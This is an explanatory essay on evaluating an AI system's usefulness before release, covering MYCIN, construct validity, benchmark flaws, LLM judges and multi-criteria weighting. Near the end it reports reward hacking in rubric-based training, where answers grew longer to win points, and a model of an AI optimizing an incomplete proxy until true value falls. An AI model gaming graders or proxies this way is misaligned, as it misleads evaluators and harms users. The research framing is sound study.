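# How to judge the usefulness of an AI system before release when its goals cannot be fully specified

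## What makes an AI system useful, and why is that hard to state in advance?

An AI system is useful to the extent that people's work or lives go better with it than with their best alternative. Developers, employers and public bodies want to know whether a system is useful before anyone depends on it. But for much of the work people now give to AI, such as research help, advice, writing or care, nobody can specify beforehand exactly what a good result would be.

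Most of these systems are built on a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to write text in reply to a request. An agent is a language model that can also act, by searching, running programs and editing files over many steps. Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed way of scoring the answers. A benchmark is one kind of offline test, which uses stored or constructed tasks and no live users. In many of these tests, software (often another language model) grades the responses. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) describes such automated evaluations as increasingly central to how organisations compare AI capabilities, because they scale well and treat different models alike.

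Release is the decision to let people use a system, whether they are the public or the staff of one office. Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) observe in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* that developers still rely on static benchmarks in their release criteria, although these tests are poorly suited to showing how a system performs in real use. They cite a survey in which fewer than 6% of generative AI evaluations up to December 2023 considered how people and the system interact.

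A government department, for example, might be considering an assistant for its policy analysts, who write two-page briefing notes for ministers covering the decision that is due, the evidence and the cost of each option. An analyst types in the question, and the assistant searches the department's files and drafts a note with references. The analyst then checks the draft, rewrites it where necessary and signs it. The department has a working version and must decide whether to give it to everyone. It reasonably hopes that ministers will make better decisions as a result, but that hope is a very poor specification of what the assistant should do.

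### Capability, usability and usefulness

Capability is what a system can do under the conditions of a test. The assistant might be able to find the five relevant documents among fifty thousand. A system may perform poorly even when each of its parts performs well on its own. Microsoft's *Assessing AI system performance* describes the PeopleLens, a pair of smart glasses that tells blind children who is near them. Its developers combined a state-of-the-art model for locating people in an image with a face-recognition algorithm that had been more than 90% accurate. On realistic data, in which people did not always face the camera, the combined system recognised 10% of them.

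Usability is how well people can use a system for some purpose. *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2018), an International Organization for Standardization (ISO) standard confirmed as current in 2023, divides it into effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction. Effectiveness is the "accuracy and completeness with which users achieve specified goals". Efficiency relates the resources they use, such as time, effort and money, to the results they get. Satisfaction is how well their physical, cognitive and emotional responses to using the system meet their needs and expectations. Usability is often called user-friendliness, but ISO considers that term too narrow.

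The standard treats usability as an outcome of use rather than an attribute of the product, so the same assistant may be usable at a desk and unusable on a phone in a corridor. It also assumes that someone has specified the users, goals and context. Without a specified goal, an evaluator cannot measure effectiveness, or efficiency, which compares the resources used with the results achieved. Satisfaction is then the only component an evaluator can still easily ask about, and it does not follow capability closely. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) found no statistically detectable difference in satisfaction among users of the top three consumer chat assistants, although the models keep changing places on the leaderboards.

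Usefulness adds a comparison that the definition of usability lacks. For a stated group of people, a stated task and a stated period, it is

*U* = E[*V* with the system] − E[*V* with the best alternative] − *C*

Here *V* is the value of the outcomes, and E[ ] is the expected value, which is the average over possible cases, weighted by their probability. *C* is the extra cost of using the system rather than the alternative, including fees, training and the time people spend checking. Each item counts in either *V* or *C*, not both. Nobody can observe *U* directly, so every test of it relies on indicators, and evaluators need separate evidence that those indicators measure the right thing (their construct validity).

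*Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) similarly defines utility as the change in a person's ability to reach a goal through interaction with an AI system, for a given user, goal, context and time. Its baseline is the same person either before any exposure to the system or working unassisted. The best alternative is a stricter baseline, because most analysts already have help from colleagues, templates, last year's note on the same subject and perhaps another AI system.

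An assistant's usefulness depends heavily on what it is compared with, as an invented example shows. Suppose the department gives 100 points to a sound note, meaning one that serves the decision, and 0 to a note that misleads the minister or comes too late. Analysts who are new to a subject produce a sound note 60% of the time on their own and 80% of the time with the assistant. Specialists do so 90% of the time on their own and 91% with it. With the assistant, both groups spend an extra half-hour per note tracing the draft's claims back to the files, which the department counts as a loss of 5 points. In the last row of the table, the new analysts already have a general chatbot, with which they produce a sound note 78% of the time.

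| Group | Best alternative | Value with the assistant | Value with the alternative | Extra cost | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New analysts | Working alone | 80 | 60 | 5 | +15 |
| Specialists | Working alone | 91 | 90 | 5 | −4 |
| New analysts | General chatbot | 80 | 78 | 5 | −3 |

The assistant is the same in every row. In an office of three new analysts and seven specialists, all working alone and writing equally many notes, it adds an average of 1.7 points per note, yet the seven specialists would be better off without it. A release decision based on that kind of average could overlook them.

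Something similar happens with AI scribes, which draft a doctor's notes from the conversation with the patient. In the interviews for *Implementation Evaluation of an AI Scribing Tool in the Ambulatory Setting*, many doctors who did not use the scribe said that their note-writing was already efficient and that they would gain nothing, while several others had adapted to the tool. These are opinions from a single site, and doctors may misjudge their own efficiency, but the non-users were right to compare the scribe with the way they already wrote notes.

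### MYCIN: good advice that nobody used

MYCIN is the classic case of a capable system without users. A group at Stanford built it in the 1970s to advise doctors on antibiotics for severe infections. It was an expert system, a program that reasons from rules supplied by human specialists.

*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) tested MYCIN on ten difficult cases of meningitis. MYCIN, five Stanford faculty specialists, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student each prescribed a treatment from the same written summaries, and the researchers added the treatment each patient had received. Eight outside specialists judged all ten prescriptions for each case without knowing who had written them, or that one of the prescribers was a computer. They rated 65% of MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable. The five faculty specialists averaged 55.5%, ranging from 42.5%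 to 62.5%.

MYCIN narrowly came first, with 52 favourable ratings out of 80 against 50 for the best faculty member. For judging usefulness, the relevant comparison is with the treatment the patients actually received, which got 46. Ten cases are too few to settle much about a gap of six ratings, but they do support Yu and colleagues' claim that MYCIN's choices compared favourably with those of specialists. The researchers left open whether doctors would accept the program, how it would affect patients, what it would cost and what its legal implications would be.

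Those questions remained unanswered. By the time the study appeared, MYCIN had been left unchanged for some months and was kept for demonstrations and student projects. *Major Lessons from This Work*, the developers' closing account, records that they had intended from the start to test the program on hospital wards but never did. *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems* gives their reasons. Most doctors seemed satisfied with how they already chose antibiotics and felt no need for advice. To use MYCIN, they would have had to find a free terminal, log on and type in answers, many of them laboratory results that another Stanford computer already held. When the computer was busy, a consultation could have taken 30 minutes or even an hour. Two of the project's medical experts were leaving, money for extending the program's knowledge was hard to find, and the developers had become more interested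 in building something better.

Later accounts often add legal concerns to the reasons for stopping. *Artificial Intelligence Based Approaches to Identify Molecular Determinants of Exceptional Health*, for example, blames both legal concerns and 30 minutes of data entry. The data entry time matches what the developers wrote, but they did not list legal risk among their reasons, so it is better to treat it as a worry of the time than as the established cause.

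The developers predicted that doctors would reject MYCIN and never offered it to them, so nobody measured its usefulness. *The Problem of Evaluation*, another of their chapters, lays out nine steps in the life of such a system. Step four is a structured test of its advice, step five is a test of its acceptability to users, and studies of its large-scale usefulness wait until step seven. MYCIN stopped after step four. Its successor ONCOCIN, which helped manage chemotherapy, lends the prediction some support. The developers designed it to fit the clinic's routine, where it replaced a paper form and took 5 to 7 minutes per patient, and doctors at Stanford had it in limited use from May 1981. *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety*, a review of recent clinical systems, reports that technically sound tools still sometimes fall out of use after deployment because they conflict with established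 clinical routines.

### Why the goal resists specification

MYCIN's developers used the opinion of specialists as their standard because the task offered nothing firmer. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, described the difficulty in 1973. *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (2025) recounts his idea that a well-structured problem has a definite criterion for testing any proposed solution. Chess is well-structured in this sense, but writing a briefing note is not. *Evaluating Ill-Defined Tasks in Large Language Models* (2026) calls tasks "ill-defined" when their goals, constraints or evaluation criteria are under-specified or open to interpretation. Weidinger and colleagues point out that developers of generative AI often design their systems to be open-ended, which adds to the difficulty because it is hard to say precisely what to measure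 in a system meant for almost anything. Five features of such work make its goal hard to define.

An AI system's goal has many parts, and improving one can worsen another. The doctors who had treated the ten meningitis patients chose drugs that worked against the infection every time. But they prescribed two or three drugs in eight of the cases, and in six of those eight, one drug or none would have been enough. Whether that was good treatment depends on how much it matters to avoid unnecessary drugs. Similarly, a briefing note should be accurate, complete, short, balanced and on time, but making it more complete makes it longer. Mondal and Bhardwaj therefore keep utility as a list of separate indicators. They warn that "aggregation is itself a form of concealment" and allow a weighted total only for reporting.

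People, including experts, also disagree about what is good. When the MYCIN group went back over its data, it found that two of the eight evaluators, picked at random, would disagree about whether a prescription was acceptable roughly 4 times in 10. Neither a few odd cases nor differences in strictness explained the disagreement, and rival schools of thought explained very little of it. The developers had once wanted a majority of experts to approve MYCIN's advice in 90% of cases before any clinical use, but they came to think this unrealistic because specialists did not approve of one another's advice that often. In the department, the minister may want a firm recommendation while the senior official wants an even-handed list of options, and the assistant's developers cannot determine by testing which of them is right.

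What counts as good also depends on context. Critics of an early MYCIN study, in which all the evaluators came from Stanford, pointed out that prescribing habits and bacterial drug resistance vary by region. Advice that was right in California might therefore have been wrong in Boston. Similarly, a note that suits a minister who has followed pensions for ten years will be useless to a successor who has just taken office.

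Some of the goal becomes clear only during the work. In a 1973 paper on planning, Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber called certain problems "wicked". According to the summary in *Position* (2026), one feature of such problems is that attempts to act on them clarify what the problem is. For example, an analyst writing a note on rent subsidies for the minister may find, after reading three documents, that the shortage of building land matters more. The best note then answers a question the minister did not ask. Graders, too, may discover some of their criteria only as they read the drafts. MYCIN's developers reported that they would not have learned what clinical use required without first building a program that fell short of it.

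Finally, the results of using a system arrive late and depend partly on luck. The MYCIN group rejected patient recovery as a measure of advice on antibiotics, though it seems the obvious one, because some patients die despite the best available treatment and others recover despite the wrong drug. A minister's decision on pensions may take a decade to prove wise or foolish, and by then a recession or an election will have affected the outcome. Effects on users can also be slow. An analyst who has let the assistant write every first draft for two years may produce better notes than before but be worse at writing one alone, which no test in the first week could detect. By the time the results are known, the system may be out of date, as MYCIN was within five years of the end of work on it, because new antibiotics had changed the treatment of many common infections.

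## How can a test measure something as vague as usefulness?

Social scientists have measured things that nobody can observe directly, such as ideology and democracy, for more than fifty years. In *Position*, a 2025 paper on evaluating generative AI, Hanna Wallach and colleagues argue that evaluators of AI systems face the same task and can use the same methods. They adapt a framework from political science that turns a loose idea into a number in separate steps, so that people can argue about what a word should mean without also arguing about how to measure it.

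### From a vague idea to a number

The background concept is everything people mean by a word. In the department considering a briefing-note assistant, an analyst may call it useful because it saves an afternoon, and a minister because notes arrive with a clear recommendation. The finance office may hope it lets fewer people write more notes. If the department asks only its software team what "useful" means, it will probably miss some of these meanings, and nobody will notice until the people who hold them are disappointed.

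The department then has to choose one meaning of usefulness and define it as a construct. It might choose the rise in the share of sound notes compared with present practice, with a deduction for the effort of checking. The definition would cover two-page notes by its own analysts over the next year. Test designers often skip this step. Wallach and colleagues give the example of StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two benchmarks of stereotyping that define a stereotype only broadly. The paid online workers who helped build them had to rely on their own ideas, for instance about whether a true generalisation counts. Graders asked only to rate "usefulness" from 1 to 5 would be in the same position. One might reward brevity and another completeness, so their average score would not measure either quality.

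The next step is to choose indicators, which are things an evaluator can observe. For the assistant, they might be whether the files support each factual claim, whether the note gives the cost of every option, whether it addresses the decision that is due, and how many minutes pass before the analyst signs it. The department also has to state how the indicators combine, including any weights. The danger is choosing an indicator because it is easy to count. If the indicator were the number of references, a note with ten references to the wrong documents would score higher than a better note with two references to the right ones.

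To turn indicators into scores, the department needs graders, written instructions, a way to add up the results and a sample of notes. Mistakes at this stage can be mundane. Wallach and colleagues describe how a software bug could leave one indicator out of the total. The sample may also be wrong, since forty questions from last year's housing files may not show how well the system will handle a spring spent mostly on pension reform.

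Finally, evaluators draw a claim from the scores. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a system that solves 15 of 20 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. This is reasonable evidence that the system can also answer textbook questions in linear algebra, but much weaker evidence that it reasons like a human expert, because reasoning includes common sense and adaptability, which Olympiad problems hardly test. The wider the gap between what evaluators measured and what they claim, the stronger the evidence they need. If 34 of the assistant's 40 housing drafts are sound, the department has evidence about the quality of its housing drafts, but not yet enough to claim that ministers will make better decisions. The paper adds that a test too weak to support a broad claim may still support a narrow one, so the department need not discard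 its result.

### Five ways to check a test

Researchers use much the same set of checks to see whether a test measures what its designers intend, but they don't all group those checks the same way. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) places them all under construct validity, while Salaudeen and colleagues keep some of them separate.

A test has face validity if it looks reasonable to people who know the work. Counting the lines of code that programmers write with an AI assistant lacks face validity as a test of usefulness, because programmers know that a longer program isn't necessarily better. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists lines of code among the proxies, or measurable stand-ins, that researchers should not confuse with the outcome. However, face validity is a matter of opinion, and a test that looks reasonable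 can still measure something else.

A test has content validity if it covers all the important parts of the construct. The study in which specialists judged MYCIN's prescriptions would lack content validity as a test of usefulness, because it left out how long a consultation took and whether doctors wanted advice. Its designers never said it was a test of usefulness.

Convergent validity means that separate measures of the same thing agree. In late 2024 the UK's Department for Business and Trade tried out Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into office software, for three months. The department's *Microsoft 365 Copilot evaluation* reports small time savings on most tasks, with the largest on written work, but no evidence that these savings improved productivity. Computing's *UK government trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot reveals no clear productivity boost* reports that staff made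 slides more than seven minutes faster on average, but then had to correct them because the quality was worse. In the UK Government's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment*, a separate trial across departments, 82% of users said they would not want to go back to working without it. Time saved, productivity and users' wishes are all possible measures of usefulness, and here they disagree. The department's pilot can't show which one to trust, because most licences went to volunteers, only about 300 people agreed to let the department analyse their data, and a small gain in productivity could have gone undetected.

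Discriminant validity means that a test does not agree too closely with tests of something else. If the department ranks ten assistants by usefulness and gets the same order as it would by ranking how polished their prose is, it has probably measured fluency.

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) looked for such failures by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks and comparing the rankings. One benchmark was BBQ, a set of questions about social stereotypes that is often the only bias test reported when a new commercial model is announced. Ranking the models by BBQ accuracy gave results closer to the rankings from reasoning tests than to those from other bias tests. In a typical item, Maria and John go to the gym, and the model must say who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell, and a model may get it wrong because of bias or simply because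 it reasons poorly.

Desai and colleagues also compared tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal (declining harmful requests) by how they were graded. Some used an LLM judge, a language model that grades an AI system's outputs. Tests that used this method ranked models similarly, and once the researchers controlled for the grading method, testing the same subject no longer predicted similar rankings. If two LLM judges agree that the assistant is useful, some of that agreement may come from their shared method. Comparing a judge's scores with a different kind of measure, such as the time analysts spend rewriting the drafts, would be more informative.

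A test has criterion validity when its scores agree with an outcome outside the test that people already accept as a standard. For AI agents, *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) notes that an important question is whether a score predicts performance in real use. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of programming problems from open-source projects, did badly on this check. It uses automated tests to decide whether an agent's code change works. The evaluation group METR asked four maintainers from three of the projects to review AI-written changes, 296 in all according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in their decisions. The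 agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and, unlike human programmers, could not revise their work after feedback. METR therefore treats the result as a warning about inferring usefulness from a score, and does not claim to have found a fundamental limit on what agents can do.

### What a score misses and what it wrongly includes

Most failures of construct validity take one of two forms, and a test can have both. In construct underrepresentation, a test leaves out part of what it should measure, as when it checks a briefing note's references but ignores its costings. In construct-irrelevant variance, scores vary for reasons unrelated to the construct, as when graders favour long notes.

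The length of an answer can decide which system comes first. HealthBench is a benchmark of health conversations that grades answers against rubrics, which are written lists of criteria. Because longer answers can pick up more points, its newer version introduced a correction, which *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) also applies to the older HealthBench Hard:

*s*′ = *s* − *c*(ℓ − 2000)

Here *s* is the original score on a scale from 0 to 1, ℓ is the length of the answer in characters, and *s*′ is the corrected score. On HealthBench Hard, *c* is 0.0000784, so every 1,000 characters beyond the first 2,000 lower the score by 7.84 points out of 100. KMed-31B wrote about 4,100 characters per answer and lost about 16.5 points, while GPT-5.6-sol wrote about 1,700 and gained about 2.4. Their corrected scores are 25.3 for KMed-31B and 41.2 for GPT-5.6-sol. Undoing the correction gives original scores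 of about 41.7 and 38.9, so KMed-31B was ahead before it was applied.

The correction is crude, because it penalises a sentence of padding as much as a necessary warning. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested padding and completeness separately, using 50 pairs of answers in which the longer one added elaboration but no new facts, and 25 in which the shorter one was a full answer cut to about 40% of its length. Three of the LLM judges tested nearly always preferred the full answer to the cut one, as they should, but they also tended to prefer the padded answer to the original.

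The problem gets worse when developers train a system to raise its score. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), answers grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters during training. Longer answers met more of the criteria that rewarded including something, while criteria that penalised unwanted content showed essentially no link with length. These are correlations, and the researchers do not claim that the rubric caused the growth. They note, however, that each additional claim in an answer adds a chance of error.

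The department could run a similar check in an afternoon. It could take twenty good notes, pad them without adding facts, and have them graded again. If the scores rise, length is affecting them. It could then delete the cost estimates from the original notes and have those graded again. If the scores stay the same, the test is not measuring whether a note gives the costs of its options.

### What reviewers found in 445 benchmarks

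Bean and colleagues studied how often published benchmarks have such faults. They began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, held between 2018 and 2024. They narrowed these to 445 papers that introduced benchmarks for language models, using a keyword search, a first screening by a language model and a manual check. Twenty-nine experts in the two fields then answered questions about each paper, covering what it set out to measure, its tasks, its scoring and its claims.

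Nearly every paper had at least one weakness. About 78% defined what they measured, but almost half of those definitions were of contested ideas, such as harmlessness. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and about 12% took all their items from readily available datasets. Only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models, so readers of the rest could not tell whether one model's lead was due to chance. Just over half (53%) offered any evidence of construct validity, and 31% compared their test with a more realistic setting. That last figure matters most for usefulness, because a score with no link to real work is weak evidence that a system improves that work.

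Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations. Designers should define what they want to measure, measure nothing else, choose representative tasks and acknowledge the limits of any data they reuse. They should also check for contamination (test items that a model has already seen in training), compare models statistically, analyse the errors and justify the test's construct validity. Exams that forbid calculators are one example of unrepresentative tasks in the review. Exam writers pick numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score would not predict how it handles larger numbers.

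The percentages are approximate because only one expert coded most papers, and where two experts coded a paper independently, their agreement was only moderate. The review also left out benchmarks that companies release without a conference paper, which may be better or worse. But its main criticisms would still apply to a test that the department wrote itself. The department can more easily use real tasks than most benchmark designers can, because it has years of real questions in its files.

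### Finding constructs in a table of scores

With enough scores, evaluators can also check statistically which tests measure the same thing. Psychologists do this with the latent factor model, which treats every score as a mixture of a few hidden quantities plus error. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, applies it to language models. Its basic form is

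*x* = *Lf* + *e*

Here *x* is the list of scores that one system received on *p* tests, and *f* is a shorter list of *k* hidden quantities, called factors. *L* is a table with *p* rows and *k* columns. Its entries, called loadings, give the change in each score when a factor rises by one unit. The error *e* is the part of the scores that the factors do not explain, such as the effect of one test's odd wording. If two tests measure the same construct, both should have positive loadings on the same factor. This is called convergent validity. A test of something else should have a lower loading on that factor, which is called discriminant validity.

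The same method works on drafts instead of systems. Suppose the department scores several hundred drafts in eight ways, puts all the scores on a common scale with a standard deviation of 1, and finds two uncorrelated factors. Four of the eight measures might have these invented loadings:

| Measure | Factor 1 | Factor 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of claims that the files support | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| Specialist's verdict | 0.7 | 0.1 |
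| LLM judge's rating | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Length of the draft | 0.0 | 0.9 |

Factor 1 looks like soundness and factor 2 like wordiness, although these names are people's interpretations of the numbers. On this scale, the square of a loading is the share of a measure's variation that the factor explains. Soundness therefore explains 9% of the variation in the judge's ratings, wordiness explains 49%, and neither explains the remaining 42%. The loadings also imply a correlation of 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.28 between the judge and the specialist, and 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 between the judge and length. Because the judge's ratings are more closely related to length than to the specialist's assessment, the department should not use this judge without correcting it.

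Kearns fitted the statistical model to the scores of 4,395 language models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a benchmark of puzzles such as working out dates and detecting sarcasm. One factor explained 72% of the variation that the tasks shared, and 15 of the tasks loaded more heavily on it than on any other factor. Kearns interprets this factor as a stand-in for model size rather than general ability, because larger models did better on nearly everything. Size accounted for 47% of the variation in the factor, so it explains much of the factor but perhaps not all of it.

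Kearns then let size influence the factors directly and replaced the model's straight-line relationship between factors and scores with an S-shaped one. Three factors replaced the dominant one, explaining 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation. Kearns argues that including size revealed that the dominant factor was not real. However, the S-shaped relationship alone produced almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%), so it probably explains most of the change.

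The new model also predicted scores on unseen tasks with a lower average squared error than a rival method (1.16 against 1.47), but the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.64), and about 70% of it came from a single task. None of the 19 tasks measures what a person achieved with an AI model's help, so no factor analysis of these scores could have revealed a usefulness factor.

### Is usefulness too dependent on context?

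A sceptic might reply that better statistics cannot help, because usefulness varies so much with context that the word has no single meaning. In the earlier invented example, the same assistant added 15 points per note for new analysts and took away 4 for specialists. Wallach and colleagues accept part of this argument. They think evaluators cannot judge a test's validity apart from its context and have to re-examine that validity for each new use.

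But the definition stayed the same for both groups, and only the value changed. The objection does show that an assistant has no single usefulness score that holds everywhere.

A more technical version of the objection is that the parts of usefulness may not correlate. If accurate drafts are no quicker to finish than inaccurate ones, a latent factor model may find no single factor behind accuracy and speed. But that model assumes that a hidden quantity produces the scores, whereas some constructs are made up of their parts. Desai and colleagues mention the Apgar score for newborn babies, which combines five indicators that need not correlate with one another. Usefulness, as defined here, is similar, because better notes and saved hours both make an assistant more useful, whether or not they occur together. A weak correlation between them is therefore no evidence against the construct. Two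 measures of the same part, such as logged and self-reported working time, should still agree.

The practical answer is to report a profile, with a separate result for each stated use. Jabbour, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Framework for AI Systems in "the Wild"*, similarly advise evaluators to choose measures for the intended task and context, and to report several side by side where priorities conflict. *A shared standard for valid measurement of generative AI systems' capabilities* offers a template for stating each result: the amount of a concept in a population of instances. For the department, one such statement would be "the increase in sound notes among housing notes by new analysts". An invented profile might look like this, with 60 notes written each way in every row that the department tested:

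| Use | Sound with the assistant | Sound with the best alternative | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Housing notes by new analysts | 80% | 60% | +20 (4 to 36) |
| Housing notes by specialists | 92% | 90% | +2 (−9 to 12) |
| Urgent notes, due the same day | Not tested | Not tested | Unknown |

The 95% interval is a range of plausible values for the true difference, given how few notes there are. A full profile would also have columns for checking time and other drawbacks.

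Profiles require a lot of grading, because with a fixed number of notes, each use the department adds makes the other results less certain. Pooling the two tested rows gives a difference of 11 points with an interval from 1 to 21. That interval is narrower than the one for new analysts and about as wide as the one for specialists, but the pooled figure describes neither group. The department also has to think of the uses in advance, and analysts will ask an open-ended assistant questions that nobody listed. The profile supports no claim about those questions until someone tests them or shows that they closely resemble a use already tested.

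## How can several aims be combined into one verdict?

A profile reports each result separately, but the department must still choose one assistant, or none. Suppose two candidates remain, A and B, and the department has scored them on three aims after analysts tried both on similar notes. Accuracy is the share of drafts without a serious error. Time saved is measured in hours per note, after subtracting the time spent on checking and correction, so 0.4 means 24 minutes. Ease of checking is the share of faulty drafts in which the analyst catches the error. The scores are invented for illustration.

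| Assistant | Accuracy | Time saved | Ease of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

### Dominance, thresholds and weighted sums

One option dominates another if it is at least as good on every aim and better on at least one. People can use this rule without agreeing on how much each aim matters, as long as they agree on which direction is better for each. The UK's Government Analysis Function, in *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024), places the dominance check before the weighting of criteria. It warns against discarding a dominated option if cost is not among the criteria, since that option may be cheaper. Here neither assistant dominates, because A is more accurate and B is better on the other two aims.

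A minimum threshold excludes any option that falls below a set level on one aim, however well it does on the rest. *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (2024), a supplement to the UK Treasury's guidance on public spending, applies thresholds first, then dominance, and uses weights only if several options survive. A threshold suits a legal duty, such as keeping secret files from analysts without clearance, because nothing can make up for a shortfall. It is harder to defend for accuracy. B would fail a minimum of 0.75 but pass one of 0.70. If the department graded 60 of B's drafts, the 95% interval for B's accuracy would run from about 0.58 to 0.82, so the test could not show whether B meets the 0.75 minimum.

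A weighted sum lets strength on one aim make up for weakness on another. The standard work on such trade-offs is Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*, first published in 1976. The simplest form of their approach is

*V* = *w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + *w*₃*v*₃

Here the *v*s are an option's scores, and the *w*s are weights that add up to 1. Equal weights give A 0.60 and B 0.70, so B wins. They also imply an exchange rate, in which a loss of 0.1 in accuracy (ten more faulty drafts in every hundred) counts the same as a loss of six minutes per note. Few ministers would accept that rate if someone stated it explicitly.

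The sum is valid only if the trade-off between any two aims does not depend on the level of a third, a condition called mutual preferential independence. According to the Government Analysis Function, a practical sign that this condition fails is that people asked to compare two aims answer "it depends". An analyst might well say that the value of accuracy depends on how easy the remaining errors are to catch. *Measurable Multiattribute Value Functions* (2022) adds that the usual scoring methods rely on two further conditions, difference independence and difference consistency. Difference independence requires, for example, that raising accuracy from 0.7 to 0.8 is worth the same whatever the other scores are.

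Keeney and Raiffa also considered uncertain results, where a weighted sum of averages can hide how often good qualities occur together. For example, one assistant might produce a quick, accurate note half the time and a slow, faulty one the other half. Another might produce a quick but faulty note half the time and an accurate but slow one the other half. Both have the same average accuracy and speed, and therefore the same weighted sum, but only the first gives the analyst notes that are both quick and accurate. If that combination matters, the department should score it directly.

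### How much the winner depends on the weights

The effect of equal weights depends on where each scale ends, so they are not neutral. If a score of 1 for time meant five hours saved instead of one, the time scores would fall to 0.08 and 0.16. Equal weights would then favour A, by 0.493 to 0.487, although neither assistant had changed.

Swing weighting avoids this problem. The evaluator asks how much it matters to move from the worst score to the best on an aim's scale, rather than how important the aim is. The Treasury supplement gives the example of buying a family car. Safety is very important, but if all the cars on offer are about equally safe, it should have little weight in choosing between them.

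The department can then work out which weights would change the result. Suppose it fixes the weight of ease of checking at 0.2 and gives accuracy a weight of *w*, which leaves 0.8 − *w* for time saved:

*V*(A) = 0.9*w* + 0.4(0.8 − *w*) + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.42 + 0.5*w*

*V*(B) = 0.7*w* + 0.8(0.8 − *w*) + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.76 − 0.1*w*

A wins if 0.6*w* > 0.34, so *w*, the weight of accuracy, must be more than about 0.57. If the weight of ease of checking can also vary, A wins only when the weight of accuracy exceeds the weight of time saved by more than 1/3.

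Suppose the people consulted give accuracy weights from 0.3 to 0.5. B scores higher than A throughout that range, by 0.73 to 0.57 at a weight of 0.3 and by 0.71 to 0.67 at 0.5, so they can agree on B without agreeing on the weights. This is a stronger finding than a single total of 0.70, which depends on one set of weights that nobody could defend to the second decimal place. If the minister's office insisted on a weight of 0.6, A would score higher, by 0.72 to 0.70, and the department would know that it had to resolve the disagreement over how much weight to give accuracy.

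In the Treasury supplement's worked example, option A beats option C by 85 to 78.5. Raising the weight of one criterion from 50% to 60%, and lowering two others, puts C ahead by 83 to 82.5. However, C's score on the first criterion is 40 in one table and 80 in the next. If 40 is correct, A wins under both sets of weights. Testing a range of weights therefore protects a verdict against disagreement about values, but not against a wrong score.

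The supplement permits this kind of analysis only for narrowing a long list of options. It requires a cost-benefit or cost-effectiveness analysis for the final choice. The Government Analysis Function also leaves money out of the weights. The department should leave licence fees out of its weights too, and compare the winning system with what its analysts already use.

### When an aim is missing from the list

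The department may also have left something out, such as whether the notes are balanced. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) studied what happens when a powerful system pursues an incomplete list of aims in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their mathematical model, a person cares about *L* attributes of the world and wants more of each, but resources are limited, so the attributes cannot all rise forever. The person gives a robot a proxy that covers only some of the attributes, and the robot keeps changing the world to raise that proxy as far as it can.

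One of their examples is a system that recommends content. Its designers value advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community equally, but the proxy includes only the first two. The squares of the four amounts cannot sum to more than 100. Suppose the first two amounts start at 1 each and the other two at 7 each, for a true total of 16. If the system shifts resources evenly from the second pair to the first, the true total rises to 20 when all four amounts reach 5, then falls to about 14.1, below where it started, as the second pair reaches zero. The proxy rises throughout, from 2 to about 14.1.

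The general theorem allows much larger losses under two main conditions. First, for any level of value, the states of the world that are both possible and at least that good must form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, a big enough change in any direction must lead to something impossible or undesirable, which can happen when each attribute brings diminishing returns. Second, at least one attribute omitted from the proxy must be able to fall far enough before it reaches a floor. However low a level of value we choose, a low enough floor then guarantees that optimizing the proxy eventually takes the person below that level. This holds whichever attributes the proxy includes, as long as it omits at least one.

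Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also describe ways to avoid the loss. The robot could hold the omitted attributes constant, although that is hard when nobody can list them. Or the person could revise the proxy at regular intervals to cover whatever matters most at the time. Their guarantee for this second method holds only if the robot changes the world slowly and does not waste resources. Without the ban on waste, the safest policy in their model is to switch the robot off immediately.

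A longer list of aims would help, but Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) argue in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* that no list will be complete. Economists and lawyers have long known that contracts leave things out. The parties cannot foresee every circumstance, writing more terms takes effort, and a court may be unable to verify some of what they care about. Sometimes the parties leave a gap deliberately because they expect to know more later. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield find close parallels to each reason in the design of goals for AI systems.

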